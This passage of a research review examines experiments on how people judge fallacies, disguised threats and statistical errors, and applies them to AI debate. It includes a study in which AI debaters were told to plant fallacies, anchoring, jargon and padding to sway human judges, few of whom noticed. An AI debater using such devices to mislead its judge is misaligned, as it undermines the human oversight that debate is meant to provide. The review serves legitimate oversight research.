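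Of the three personal attacks, people rated abuse lowest and "you too" highest in the original experiment and all eight replications, including those in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. Mean ratings ranged from 2.91 to 3.51 for abuse, from 3.47 to 4.23 for circumstantial attacks and from 3.82 to 4.54 for "you too". Sound replies scored between 4.88 and 5.29. In a further experiment with 56 secondary school pupils, ratings for "you too" did not differ significantly from those for a sound reply.

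This tolerance is understandable because, as van Eemeren and colleagues note, people expect a serious speaker's words and deeds to be consistent. But if A's criticism of the statistics is correct, B still has to fix them. Participants were less tolerant in scientific discussions, where they consistently rated "you too" as unreasonable. The instructions for those dialogues stressed that being right mattered more than agreeing with someone. Similar instructions might make a debate judge stricter, though the scientific setting itself may have caused the difference.

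Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, reports that the team used several checks to rule out the possibility that participants were simply punishing rudeness when they judged abusive attacks. The pupils also expected their friends and relatives to rate the attacks much as they did. If speakers generally know what others will condemn, they have a reason to disguise it.

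### What a disguise does to the ratings

Abusive attacks are common and often go unchallenged, even though people dislike them so much. Garssen suggests that this is because they can pass for legitimate criticism of an expert. If A says "trust me, I'm an engineer", B may fairly ask whether A really is one, but the same question is a way of shutting A up when A has claimed no expertise.

Garssen's example is a Dutch television dispute from 2007. The journalist Jort Kelder said the lawyer Bram Moszkowicz had acted immorally by representing both a businessman, who was later murdered, and the businessman's enemy. Moszkowicz replied that Kelder was a quizmaster who knew nothing about such matters. Kelder hadn't claimed to be a legal expert, so the reply left his moral criticism unanswered. According to Garssen, neither the interviewer nor other commentators objected.

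The Amsterdam team tested this explanation in two experiments, published as *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012). People judged abusive attacks less harshly when they looked like critical questions about an authority, rating these disguised attacks close to 4, the neutral midpoint.

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015), in *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, did the same with threats. In one of their examples, a woman argues with a neighbour about his barking dog. She could threaten him openly by saying she will harm the dog if he keeps denying the problem. In the disguised version, she advises him to stop the barking, since he wouldn't like it if somebody harmed his dog. This is still a threat, but she no longer says that she would be the one to carry it out.

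In the first experiment, 93 secondary school pupils gave open threats a mean rating of 2.81 and disguised threats 4.39. Sound arguments averaged 5.17 or 5.74, depending on the type. A second experiment used new dialogues and 128 older students, who gave open threats a mean rating of 2.74, disguised threats 3.76 and sound arguments about 5.6. *For your own good* (2026), a replication in China, confirmed the Dutch result.

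So changing the wording raised the rating by 1 to 1.6 points, about as much as the gap in ratings between abuse and "you too", although a textbook would give both versions the same name. This is evidence against using a fallacy's name to predict whether a judge will reject it. It also fits the Fallacy Fork, according to which the dangerous cases are those that resemble good arguments.

A milder rating doesn't always mean that the disguise fooled people. In one of the disguised threats, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, because it would be a nuisance to look for another lead. This could be a threat or just tactless advice, so a rating of 4 seems fair. The experiments also had no opponent to point out the threat, so they can't show whether an explanation would lower the rating to that of an open threat, which is what would matter in a debate.

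### Unreasonable or unconvincing?

A debate judge has to decide which answer is right, and a low rating for someone's reply doesn't determine that. A judge may think it's rude and unfair to call a witness ignorant, but still trust the witness less afterwards.

Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, argue that losing trust in this way can be rational. In the simplest version of their Bayesian model, a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one is as likely to be wrong as right. If p is the listener's initial probability for a claim and r is the probability that the source is reliable, then after the source asserts the claim, its probability is

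p(1 + r) ÷ [p(1 + r) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

Suppose a woman urges you to invest in her company, and you have no idea beforehand whether that is wise (p = 0.5). If you trust her almost completely (r = 0.99), you should become 99.5% sure that it is. If you then learn that she is a sociopath, and r falls to 0.5, you should be only 75% sure. Now suppose a doctor tells you to give up smoking, which you already thought was good advice (p = 0.8). If you learn that she smokes, and r falls by the same amount, your confidence should drop only from 99.9% to 92%.

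An attack on a source therefore most affects listeners who know little about the subject. A judge in an AI debate is usually in the investor's position, so such attacks could strongly affect verdicts. A true and relevant accusation should affect the verdict, but one that is neither could mislead the judge.

Oaksford and Hahn then adapted four of the Amsterdam dialogues, three with fallacious attacks and one with a sound attack. In the new version of the Ford dialogue, A has heard someone else praise Fords, and B says that this person knows nothing about cars. They asked 32 psychology students how convinced A should be after B's reply, from 0 to 100, rather than whether the reply was reasonable. The students also rated how convinced A had been at the start.

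When A began with a strong belief in the claim, the mean fell from 66 to 51 after the abusive attack, from 68 to 51 after the circumstantial one and from 74 to 51 after "you too". It fell from 77 to 54 after the sound attack, which targeted a researcher caught tampering with results. Across all versions of the dialogues, the fallacies taken together did not differ significantly from the sound attack.

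This is good but not conclusive evidence that people can condemn a move and still let it influence them. There were few students and only one scenario for each kind of attack, and Oaksford and Hahn call for further experiments. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. The adaptation may have changed what they were testing, because the new dialogues attack an absent third person, and by Garssen's definition an attack is an ad hominem fallacy only if its target is taking part in the discussion. An Amsterdam theorist could reply that B was fairly questioning a source and broke no rule.

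Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, ran another experiment on changes in belief and again found that people responded to how relevant the evidence was. They doubt that jurors can stop doing this when a court tells them to ignore a witness's bad character. If they are right, telling a debate judge to disregard personal attacks may not work either.

Arguments from ignorance show the same contrast between the two traditions. The Amsterdam participants rated clear-cut cases 2.56 out of 7. But in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) found that people's conviction depended on the amount of evidence, for example whether one study or fifty had failed to find an effect. Later experiments in which Hahn and colleagues varied the reliability of the source agree with this finding. People seem to accept an argument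 from ignorance when someone has searched thoroughly for evidence and reject it when it comes with no useful evidence.

How much a judge's disapproval of a fallacy matters in a debate depends on the judge's instructions. If one exposed flaw loses the debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed, a judge who saw a fallacy would have to vote against the debater who used it. A judge told only to find the right answer can disapprove of the fallacy and still be swayed by it.

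### Zenker's objections and the step to debate

The philosopher Frank Zenker accepts that people can tell these examples apart, but doubts how far the result generalises. He points out in *Why Study The Overlap Between “Ought” And “Is” Anyways?* (2010) that the project tested only four of the ten discussion rules: freedom, burden of proof, argument scheme and closure. It did not test the standpoint or usage rules, so it has no ratings for straw men or equivocation, two of the fallacies for which the theories make the clearest predictions about debate.

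Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments on straw men. People found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted the other speaker's argument than when it distorted their position. Small changes in how the sentences were connected also affected the ratings. So even if a judge can catch a straw man by comparing two sentences, how easily they do so apparently depends on what was distorted and how the sentences are connected.

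Zenker also objects that the dialogues were nearly trivial, and expects people to do worse with more realistic ones. The experiments typically had about 50 participants each, mostly young students. The Amsterdam team interprets a mean rating near 4 as doubt, but the same mean could also result if some people found a move quite reasonable and others found it quite unreasonable, and the difference would matter a lot in a debate with a single judge.

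It is also unclear what participants meant by "unreasonable". De Angelis (2012), in *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory*, discusses a dialogue in which a child asks for more pocket money and the parent threatens to box the child's ears. A participant could reject the threat because it stops the child from arguing, or because hitting children is wrong. The low scores for threats in general may likewise reflect people's morals more than their ability to spot a bad argument, so the top of the table is probably the least useful part for predicting how a judge will handle a dispute about facts.

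The dialogues also made the task easier than a debate would. Participants knew which remark to rate, and it was usually a sentence or two long. A debate judge has to find the bad step among several paragraphs of mostly good argument, on a subject both debaters know better than the judge does.

Outside the laboratory, arguments also come with emotions and named sources, which the dialogues largely left out. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), readers found fallacious arguments more convincing than average when they perceived fear, sadness or enjoyment in them, and less convincing when they perceived anger or disgust. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people judged news comments labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, and the labels biased their judgments more than they biased language models' judgments. Both sides of an AI debate would carry the same label, so that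 bias might cancel out, but the effect of emotion would not, because each debater can choose its own tone.

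## Fallacies planted in AI debates: the detective story experiment

People who judge AI debates lean towards a debater who uses persuasive tricks, at least when the opponent doesn't object to them. This is less certain for fallacies in particular. The evidence comes from an experiment published in October 2026, in which Liu and colleagues planted fallacies and three other devices in debates about detective stories.

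### Four mysteries with known culprits

In one of the four stories, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. One AI debater accuses Fiona Duncan, the thief, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, who is innocent but has coat pockets large enough to hide a necklace. The remaining stories are about a missing quarterback, a briefcase stolen on a train and a school's football trophy. In each story, the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original mystery had been most inclined to blame, so both accusations were plausible.

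The judges never saw the story, only a debate of roughly 600 to 800 words in six turns. Each debater first recounted the crime, choosing true facts that suited its side but accusing nobody, then accused its suspect, and finally gave a rebuttal. The instructions let debaters interpret the facts but not invent any, so a dishonest debater had to mislead through its choice of facts and its reasoning.

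Each story had one plain debate. For the other versions, an AI rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal, using one of four devices:

- **Fallacies:** the debater reasons fallaciously from the facts.
- **Anchoring:** the debater picks one point from the opening and keeps measuring everything else against it.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms, so that a witness's slip about the time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".
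- **Length:** the debater gives an extra reason for each conclusion.

The culprit's accuser used the device in half of these debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. There were two versions of each, for a total of 64 manipulated debates, or 68 with the plain ones.

The fallacy debates drew on seven fallacies. These are the courtroom examples that the AI received, in shortened form:

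| Fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| Hasty generalisation | The defendant once lost his temper with a coworker, so we know what he was capable of that night. |
| Straw man | The defence doubts one timestamp, so it wants you to ignore all electronic evidence. |
| False dilemma | Either the defendant was there, exactly as the witness says, or she invented the whole encounter. |
| *Post hoc ergo propter hoc* (inferring cause from sequence) | The witness changed her story after meeting the defence lawyers, so the meeting is why she changed it. |
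| Genetic fallacy (judging a claim by its origin) | Insurers funded the laboratory that invented this forensic test, so the result is worthless. |
| Moral equivalence | Filing evidence late is no different from destroying it. |
| Begging the question | His explanation was meant to mislead the police, because it was a dishonest explanation. |

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and dropped 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. The other 369 judged one debate each, and those who picked the real culprit earned a 50-cent bonus.

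### The shift towards the manipulated side

Of the judges, 66.9% sided with the first speaker when that speaker used one of the devices, and 49.7% did when the second speaker used one. The estimated effect of a device is half that gap, a shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, or about one judge in twelve.

The estimates for the separate devices are much less certain:

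| Device | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who identified the side | Judges who identified the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% | 8% |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% | 8% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% | 8% |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% | 21% |

None of the four is statistically significant, and there is no evidence that they differ. The result for fallacies is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the pooled one, so I would not read it as evidence that judges resist fallacies.

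In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker. Compared with that baseline, giving the first speaker a device gained nothing, while giving one to the second speaker gained 21 percentage points. This difference may be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates. The first speaker may also have already had most of the judges who were open to persuasion.

The result for length may not reflect a bias. The longer speeches contained a second reason with further facts from the story, and a judge who knows nothing else about the crime should give some weight to extra evidence. Jargon is a cleaner test of bias because it added no evidence, but the estimate of its effect is as uncertain as the one for fallacies.

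Judges were right slightly more than half the time, with or without a planted device, far below the 84% in Michael and colleagues' human debates. The detective debates were a poor guide to the truth even without a planted device, which left little room for a fallacy to lower judges' accuracy.

### Few judges could say what was wrong

After the verdict, judges answered questions about whether they had noticed biased debating, which side it came from and what kind it was. In the manipulated debates, 55% reported noticing some, compared with 49% in the plain debates, where none had been planted. Only 30% of judges in the manipulated debates correctly identified which side it came from, and 11% identified the planted device.

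The 24% who named the right side in the fallacy debates may have been guessing. Of the 76 people who judged one of these debates, 41 reported bias and 18 named the right side. If all 41 had picked a side at random, about 20 would have been right.

People do far better when they know they are looking for fallacies. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, participants flagged about 91% of short fallacious arguments, but every argument they saw was fallacious, so a tendency to answer yes would also have produced a high score.

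More judges probably recognized the device in fallacy debates than the 8% who identified it on the questionnaire. The questionnaire offered the description "Uses one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern", without mentioning straw men or false dilemmas, and a judge who had spotted a straw man might easily not have connected it with that description.

Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead people to discount the argument. But the judges answered these questions after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just voted against a debater has a reason to call that debater biased, so the verdicts could have shaped what judges said they had noticed and produced the same figures.

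Judges who identified the side were also no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). This is expected, since half of the devices supported the true accusation and discounting those would lead a judge away from the culprit. Judges who rated themselves more familiar with the kind of bias in the debate were just as likely to side with the manipulated debater (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.87 to 1.14). Self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, but this result gives no reason to expect that teaching judges the names of biases would protect them.

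### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, which they balanced across the four stories but did not vary between versions of the same story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also come from differences between the stories.

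There is some evidence that the second pair of stories wasn't simply harder. Among readers of the original trophy mystery, 1,161 thought the real thief guilty and 156 thought him innocent, the clearest result for any of the four culprits. Six AI judges who read the plain debates were right in 8 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke second, and in 5 of 12 when the accuser spoke first. Still, a debate can leave out whatever made a mystery easy, and people may struggle with different stories than AI judges do. An experimenter would have to swap the speakers within each story to separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

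The researchers could classify 242 of the judges' explanations, and 56 of these relied mainly on physical evidence. Of the judges who gave those 56 explanations, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence could help them.

The link between relying on physical evidence and judging correctly comes almost entirely from the necklace story, where the heel marks are the decisive clue. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on it did slightly worse than the others (12 of 19 compared with 31 of 41), and it hardly came up in the remaining two stories. The way judges' reasons were classified may also have strengthened the link. Many judges who blamed the Colonel pointed to his large pockets, a physical detail,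 but the researchers discuss those judges under "opportunity". Focusing on physical evidence also did not protect judges from the devices, since 31 of the 45 who did so in manipulated debates sided with the manipulated debater.

### Nobody answered the fallacies

The experiment's most important limitation for studying fallacies is that no opponent ever responded to one. To isolate the effect of each device, Liu and colleagues changed only one side's speeches and kept the other side's turns from the plain debate. Even in the plain debates, the AI wrote each rebuttal from a fixed summary of the opposing claim, not from the opponent's words. So it could dispute the accusation against Fiona but couldn't point out that her accuser had begged the question.

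By design, therefore, no opponent challenged the fallacy in any of the fallacy debates. The experiment shows how judges respond to an unchallenged fallacy when they also hear a case for the other side, but not how often a fallacy survives an opponent who is looking for it. Carro and colleagues are among the experimenters who do give the opponent that job. They told their AI debaters to analyse the other side's reasoning and point out its flaws.

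The fallacies were also screened, so crude ones presumably had little chance of being included. An AI judge scored every debate for quality, including its logic and evidence, and both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30. The six AI judges then compared each manipulated debate with the plain one. A debate stayed in the experiment only if at least one of them switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, the AI rewrote it.

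This selection probably makes the effect larger than it would be for an ordinary fallacy. It is still partly realistic for AI debate, because training also selects arguments that persuade the judge. But the debaters here used the devices because they were instructed to, so the experiment can't show whether trained debaters would discover them.

The experiment is also too small to test predictions about particular fallacies, such as the prediction that judges will catch a straw man more easily than a mistaken inference about causes. The plan allowed for 80 judges across all the fallacy debates, or about 11 per fallacy. With 11 judges, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 points. An experimenter would need roughly 370 judges per fallacy to distinguish reliably between one that wins over 55% of judges and one that wins over 65%.

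A much larger experiment without debates suggests that the differences are worth looking for. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) tested how 5,121 people in five European countries responded to true and false claims about the climate, some of which came with one of seven persuasion techniques. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with the true claims. But false dilemmas and appeals to authority raised agreement with false claims relative to true ones, while name-calling and phrases such as "It's that simple" lowered agreement with both.

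So a false dilemma may help a dishonest debater more than an insult, and an honest debater may lose support by using any trick. Nobody argued back in this experiment either. The versions with a technique were also longer, averaging 65 words against 42 for those without, which may explain part of the effect.

### What naming the fallacy might have changed

An opponent who notices a fallacy can answer with facts or attack the reasoning. Suppose the Colonel's accuser argues that either the thief had pockets big enough for the necklace or the necklace never left the apartment. The opponent could reply that the hostess had hung up the Colonel's coat when he arrived. Or the opponent could call the accuser's argument a false dilemma and explain that a thief might have used a purse, and Fiona had brought one.

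Two researchers at the University of Erfurt compared these kinds of reply in six online experiments, published in 2019, with 1,773 participants in total. The participants read or listened to a radio discussion in which a speaker rejected vaccination or, in one experiment, action against climate change. Some participants received no reply to the speaker, while others received one from an advocate for science who corrected the facts, exposed the speaker's technique, or did both. The researchers measured participants' attitudes and intentions before and after the discussion.

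In one discussion, the speaker says that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. The advocate corrects the facts by describing how well the vaccine's safety is monitored. Exposing the technique means calling the demand an "impossible expectation" and explaining that no medical product, not even aspirin, can meet it.

Both replies reduced the speaker's influence. Exposing the technique reduced it by 0.31 standard deviations on both attitudes and intentions, so about 62% of the people who heard the technique exposed were less swayed than the average person who didn't. Correcting the facts reduced the speaker's influence by 0.21 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.33 on intentions.

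The combination was not reliably better than either reply alone. Its estimated advantage was 0.14 standard deviations for attitudes (interval −0.04 to 0.32) and 0.09 for intentions (−0.02 to 0.20). The replies also didn't undo all the damage. In five of the six experiments, the discussion usually left people less favourable to the scientific position than before, even when an advocate replied.

If these results carry over to the detective debates, naming the fallacy would have helped, but perhaps not much. The judges had already seen the opponent dispute the accusation on its facts, and in the Erfurt experiments exposing the technique added little to a factual reply. But the Erfurt advocates answered the argument the speaker had just made, which the opponents in the detective debates couldn't do. A reply aimed at the faulty step might have worked better than the general rebuttal the judges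 read.

The Erfurt experiments also can't show that naming a technique has any effect of its own, because the advocate always explained the problem as well. The researchers looked for signs that exposing a technique worked by making the speaker's arguments seem weaker or by making people more aware of persuasion, and found none. The explanation may well matter more than the label. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (Little and Sulik, 2025) compared replies to the question "why are there still monkeys?", a popular objection to evolution. People rated literal explanations of the faulty reasoning as clearer and more persuasive than analogies that mimicked it. A debater with one paragraph to spare should probably use it to say plainly why the conclusion doesn't follow.

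The Erfurt advocate's objections were always correct, but in an AI debate an accusation of fallacy may be false, and the judge doesn't know which debater to trust. Even a perfect explanation of every fallacy would not have made the detective judges more accurate on average, because the debater who accused the real culprit used fallacies as often as the other debater. Exposing fallacies leads to better verdicts only if dishonest debaters rely on them more than honest ones do.

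## Statistical fallacies argued by both sides: mock jury experiments

Jurors, like the judges in AI debate, hear two opposing sides on subjects they may know little about. Psychologists have used mock trials to study how jurors respond to bad arguments. When each side argued a different statistical fallacy, most people accepted at least one. When one side criticised flawed research, jurors sometimes recognised the flaw, but they often just became more sceptical of every expert.

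### Two ways to misread a match

In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave 73 students a murder case to read. The victim had wounded the killer with a knife, and the killer's blood was of a type that one person in 100 has. A detective noticed that one of the victim's neighbours was wearing a bandage, and estimated a 10% chance that the neighbour was guilty. He then learned that the neighbour had the rare blood type. The students had to say whether the detective should change his estimate, and by how much.

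The mock jurors read two arguments. The prosecution argued that since only 1% of people have the suspect's blood type, there is only a 1% chance that the blood came from someone else, so the suspect is 99% likely to be guilty. The defence argued that in a city of 200,000, about 2,000 people have this blood type. The defence concluded that the match has little relevance, because it shows only that the suspect is one of 2,000 people who might have committed the crime.

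Both arguments are wrong, and the correct probability of guilt is about 92%. If 1,000 suspects each had a 10% chance of guilt, about 100 would be guilty, and all of these would have the killer's blood type. Of the 900 innocent suspects, 1%, or 9, would have it by chance. So 100 of the 109 matching suspects, or 92%, would be guilty.

The prosecution's mistake, now called the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Thompson and Schumann compare it to assuming that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer because all lawyers own one and only 10% of people do. In the murder case, the fallacy leads to an answer only seven points too high. But if the detective had initially put the chance of guilt at 1% instead of 10%, the correct answer would have been about 50%, and the prosecution's argument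 would still have led to 99%.

The defence attorney's fallacy is to ignore that almost none of the other people with the blood type are suspects. Even if the police knew nothing else about the man, the match would raise the chance of his guilt a hundredfold, from one in 200,000 to one in 2,000, though that is still small. If he were already under suspicion, with odds of guilt of 1 to 9, the same hundredfold increase would raise those odds to 100 to 9.

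Real lawyers make both mistakes. Thompson and Schumann heard the prosecutor's fallacy from an experienced prosecutor and the defence attorney's fallacy from a defence attorney, and they thought several appeal judges had accepted the latter. *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) points out that defence lawyers have also used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence, so the names can mislead.

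Each fallacy sounds like a correction of the other because it supplies something the other leaves out. The defence points out that about 2,000 innocent people match, which the prosecution overlooks. By citing the 1% figure, the prosecution reminds jurors of something the defence overlooks, that an innocent man already under suspicion would be unlikely to match. Someone who notices what one argument omits therefore has a reason to believe the other.

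### What the students believed

Fifty of the 73 students called the defence's argument correct, and 21 called the prosecution's correct. Only 16 (22%) saw that both were wrong. Fourteen called both correct, although the blood evidence is highly relevant under one argument and has very little relevance under the other.

The students' estimates were also far too low. This table shows the average probability of guilt they recommended after each argument:

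| Order of arguments | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, then defence | 42% | 29% |
| Defence, then prosecution | 18% | 20% |

Students who read the prosecution's argument first were further from 92% after they had also read the defense's argument. An opposing argument can therefore make a judgment worse, even when the argument it opposes is fallacious.

The arguments don't explain all of the error. Of the 37 students who had so far read only the prosecution's argument, 18 left the estimate at 10%, as if the blood type meant nothing. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students may have sensed something wrong with the argument and dismissed the evidence along with it. If so, an honest debater who supports a true answer with a bad argument might do worse than one who only states the evidence.

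Another of their experiments, with 144 students, included no arguments. A hair found in a robber's ski mask matched the suspect's, and an expert described how rare such a match was. Some students read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. Others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Both descriptions were true, but students estimated the probability of guilt at 72% on average after the first and 53% after the second. In the first group, 22% of students gave an estimate of exactly 98%, the figure the prosecutor's fallacy produces, compared with 4% in the second. A debater could therefore encourage a fallacy just by choosing which true description to give, and the opponent would have no false statement to quote.

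The most consistent finding is that people give such evidence too little weight. In the robbery case, the students' own starting estimates should have led to an average of 93%, but their average was 63%. People also underused statistics in two jury simulations in *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence*, and neither simulation showed signs of the prosecutor's fallacy. The fallacy may therefore be less of a danger to a judge than its fame suggests, at least when nobody phrases the evidence in a way that invites it.

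### If one side had given the correct analysis

In the murder case, the first of the three steps of exposure failed on both sides. Neither argument mentioned the other or contained the correct calculation. In an AI debate, the honest debater could explain the calculation with 1,000 suspects in less than half of the 750 characters that Michael and colleagues allowed per turn. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the students would have accepted it.

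Whether a debater would want to give the correct analysis depends on the question. Suppose the debate is about whether the suspect is more likely guilty than not. The debater arguing that he is can win with the true figure of 92%, although 99% sounds better and takes less explaining. The correct calculation doesn't help the other debater, who does best with the defence attorney's fallacy, which most of these students believed. If the two assigned answers are instead 99% and 10%, neither debater gains by mentioning 92%, so an experimenter testing debate on such a case has to make sure that one of the answers is right.

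Thompson and Schumann suggest that a lawyer worried about the prosecutor's fallacy "might do well to fight fallacy with fallacy". They warn that this makes jurors more likely to ignore good evidence. A debater trained only to win would have no reason to avoid that harm.

### Better discernment or more scepticism

Other mock trials resemble AI debate more closely, because one side presents flawed research and the other criticises it. Many of them test an assumption the US Supreme Court made in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials, and assumed that cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof would protect the jury from any that got through.

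To test whether criticism helps jurors tell good research from bad, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the research as well as the criticism. Suppose jurors rate a good study 7 out of 10 and a bad one 6. If criticism changes the ratings to 7 and 3, the jurors have become better at telling the two apart. If it changes them to 4 and 3, they have become more sceptical of all research but no better at telling good from bad. An experiment with only the bad study would show the same drop from 6 to 3 in both cases, and the experimenter might count both as successes.

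Without help, jurors notice some flaws and miss others. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read about an expert's study of witness memory. They rated the study lower if it had no control group (a comparison group that didn't receive the treatment), but not if it had a confound (a difference between the groups other than the treatment) or if the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results.

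The psychologist Margaret Kovera is more pessimistic in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, writing that jurors in several studies missed all three flaws. Differences between people may explain part of the disagreement. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes an experiment in which people who enjoy effortful thinking gave a study less credit when it lacked a control group, while people who don't enjoy it gave it similar credit either way.

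### Opposing experts

Opposing experts have mostly made jurors more sceptical. Austin describes an experiment by Levett and Kovera in which an expert in a child sexual abuse case presented research that was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. Some jurors then heard an opposing expert, who in one version criticised the research methods. These jurors gave more verdicts for the opposing expert's side, whether or not the original research was sound.

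An opposing expert can even undo what jurors have learned. Cutler and Penrod varied how well an eyewitness could see a crime. When one expert explained what makes eyewitnesses reliable, jurors paid more attention to the viewing conditions. When a second expert disputed the first, jurors trusted the eyewitness less and paid less attention to the viewing conditions.

This kind of scepticism would be a serious problem in AI debate. A juror who doubts everyone can acquit, because the prosecution has the burden of proof, but a debate judge has to pick one of two answers. If the judge distrusts both debaters equally, the choice will depend on prior beliefs, style or luck. Making the debaters better at finding flaws wouldn't help such a judge.

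Levett and Kovera's second experiment, on a sexual harassment case, was slightly more encouraging. Jurors rated research with a control group above research without one if the opposing expert had discussed the methods, but this had no effect on their verdicts. The opposing expert had found and explained the flaw, and the jurors had recognised it, so the failure came in the last part of the third step, changing the verdict.

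A later experiment by Jones and Kovera (2015) found an exception. According to Kovera's review, an opposing expert helped jurors make better-informed decisions when a visual demonstration showed them the study's flaws and why these undermined the conclusion. AI debates are usually text, so this may be a reason to let debaters draw diagrams.

### Cross-examination

In court, cross-examination means that a lawyer questions the other side's witness. (In AI debate, the term can also mean questioning a copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate went on.)

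Cross-examination has helped jurors with one of the flaws researchers have tested, a missing control group. Austin and Kovera had students hear an expert on eyewitness identification whose study either had a control group or lacked one. A lawyer either attacked the expert's credentials or asked detailed questions about the research methods. The questions about methods widened the gap between the students' ratings of the good study and the flawed one.

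The same approach failed with subtler flaws. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) tested it on a study with poor construct validity, meaning it did not properly measure what it was supposed to. In her own experiment, Austin tested it on an intelligence test that either gave inconsistent results or could be swayed by the examiner's expectations. In both experiments, informed questions did not help jurors judge the research, and in Austin's it made no difference whether a lawyer or a judge asked them.

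Austin suggests that a missing control group is easier to understand than low test reliability. If an expert says that 60% of patients recovered after taking a drug, anyone can see why it matters how many would have recovered without it. It takes longer to explain why a test with a low reliability score is a poor basis for a diagnosis. This is evidence that a judge has to understand why a flaw matters before accepting an objection, even one that an opponent can state in a paragraph.

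Lawyers also had trouble with the earlier steps. Austin asked 95 attorneys to evaluate the intelligence test. They gave it lower ratings when it was unreliable, but didn't write questions that would expose the problem to a jury. In an earlier study that Kovera reviews, attorneys questioned a good study's soundness as often as a flawed one's. AI debaters with more scientific knowledge should be better at finding and explaining flaws, but jurors would still have their own difficulties.

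### Later experiments with rebuttals and deliberation

More recent work shows that criticism can have large effects, but it doesn't always show that criticism improves discernment. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019), jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible after cross-examination about subjectivity and bias.

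Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, tested three replies to a prosecution expert who had matched a fingerprint to the defendant. A defence expert either explained that fingerprint comparison can go wrong, testified that this print was unsuitable for comparison, or testified that it was not the defendant's. All three replies changed how the 1,716 participants saw the evidence, but the two that offered a new finding about the print worked better than the general warning. This suggests that a debater should say what is wrong with the particular piece of evidence. The same effect could help a dishonest debater who invents a finding, since the judge often can't check it.

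*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) provides the best evidence that people can become more discerning without becoming more sceptical. The researchers divided 192 students into 32 juries of six and played them a recorded trial about whether industrial chemicals had given a worker cancer. Each side had an expert who had tested the chemicals on rats. One expert's study had a control group, used realistic doses and had passed peer review, while the other's had none of these. The researchers varied which side had the better study.

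A lawyer always questioned both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified. For half of the juries, the lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study. These were the experts' average credibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Cross-examination | Expert | Before the jury's discussion | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay only | Better study | 4.64 | 4.76 |
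| Credentials and pay only | Weaker study | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Flaws as well | Better study | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Flaws as well | Weaker study | 4.45 | 3.52 |

When the lawyer exposed the flaws in cross-examination, the jurors rated the two experts almost the same immediately afterward. Discussion then raised the credibility of the expert with the better study and lowered that of the other, so the jurors had not just become more cynical. They may have needed to hear the flaws explained again by someone in the room, or just more time to think. A single person judging an AI debate would have nobody to discuss it with.

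Exposing the flaws had a modest effect on verdicts. After the discussion, confidence in the verdict that fitted the better study averaged 17.5 on a 22-point scale when the lawyer had exposed the flaws and 16.5 otherwise. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on that verdict. The others chose the wrong one or failed to agree within half an hour.

The design also made the jurors' task easier than a debate judge's would be. The lawyers attacked the methods of the weaker study but never those of the better one, so a juror could have reached the right verdict just by distrusting whichever study was attacked. In an AI debate, the dishonest debater would attack the better study too.

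## False premises the judge already believes: debates on science and controversy

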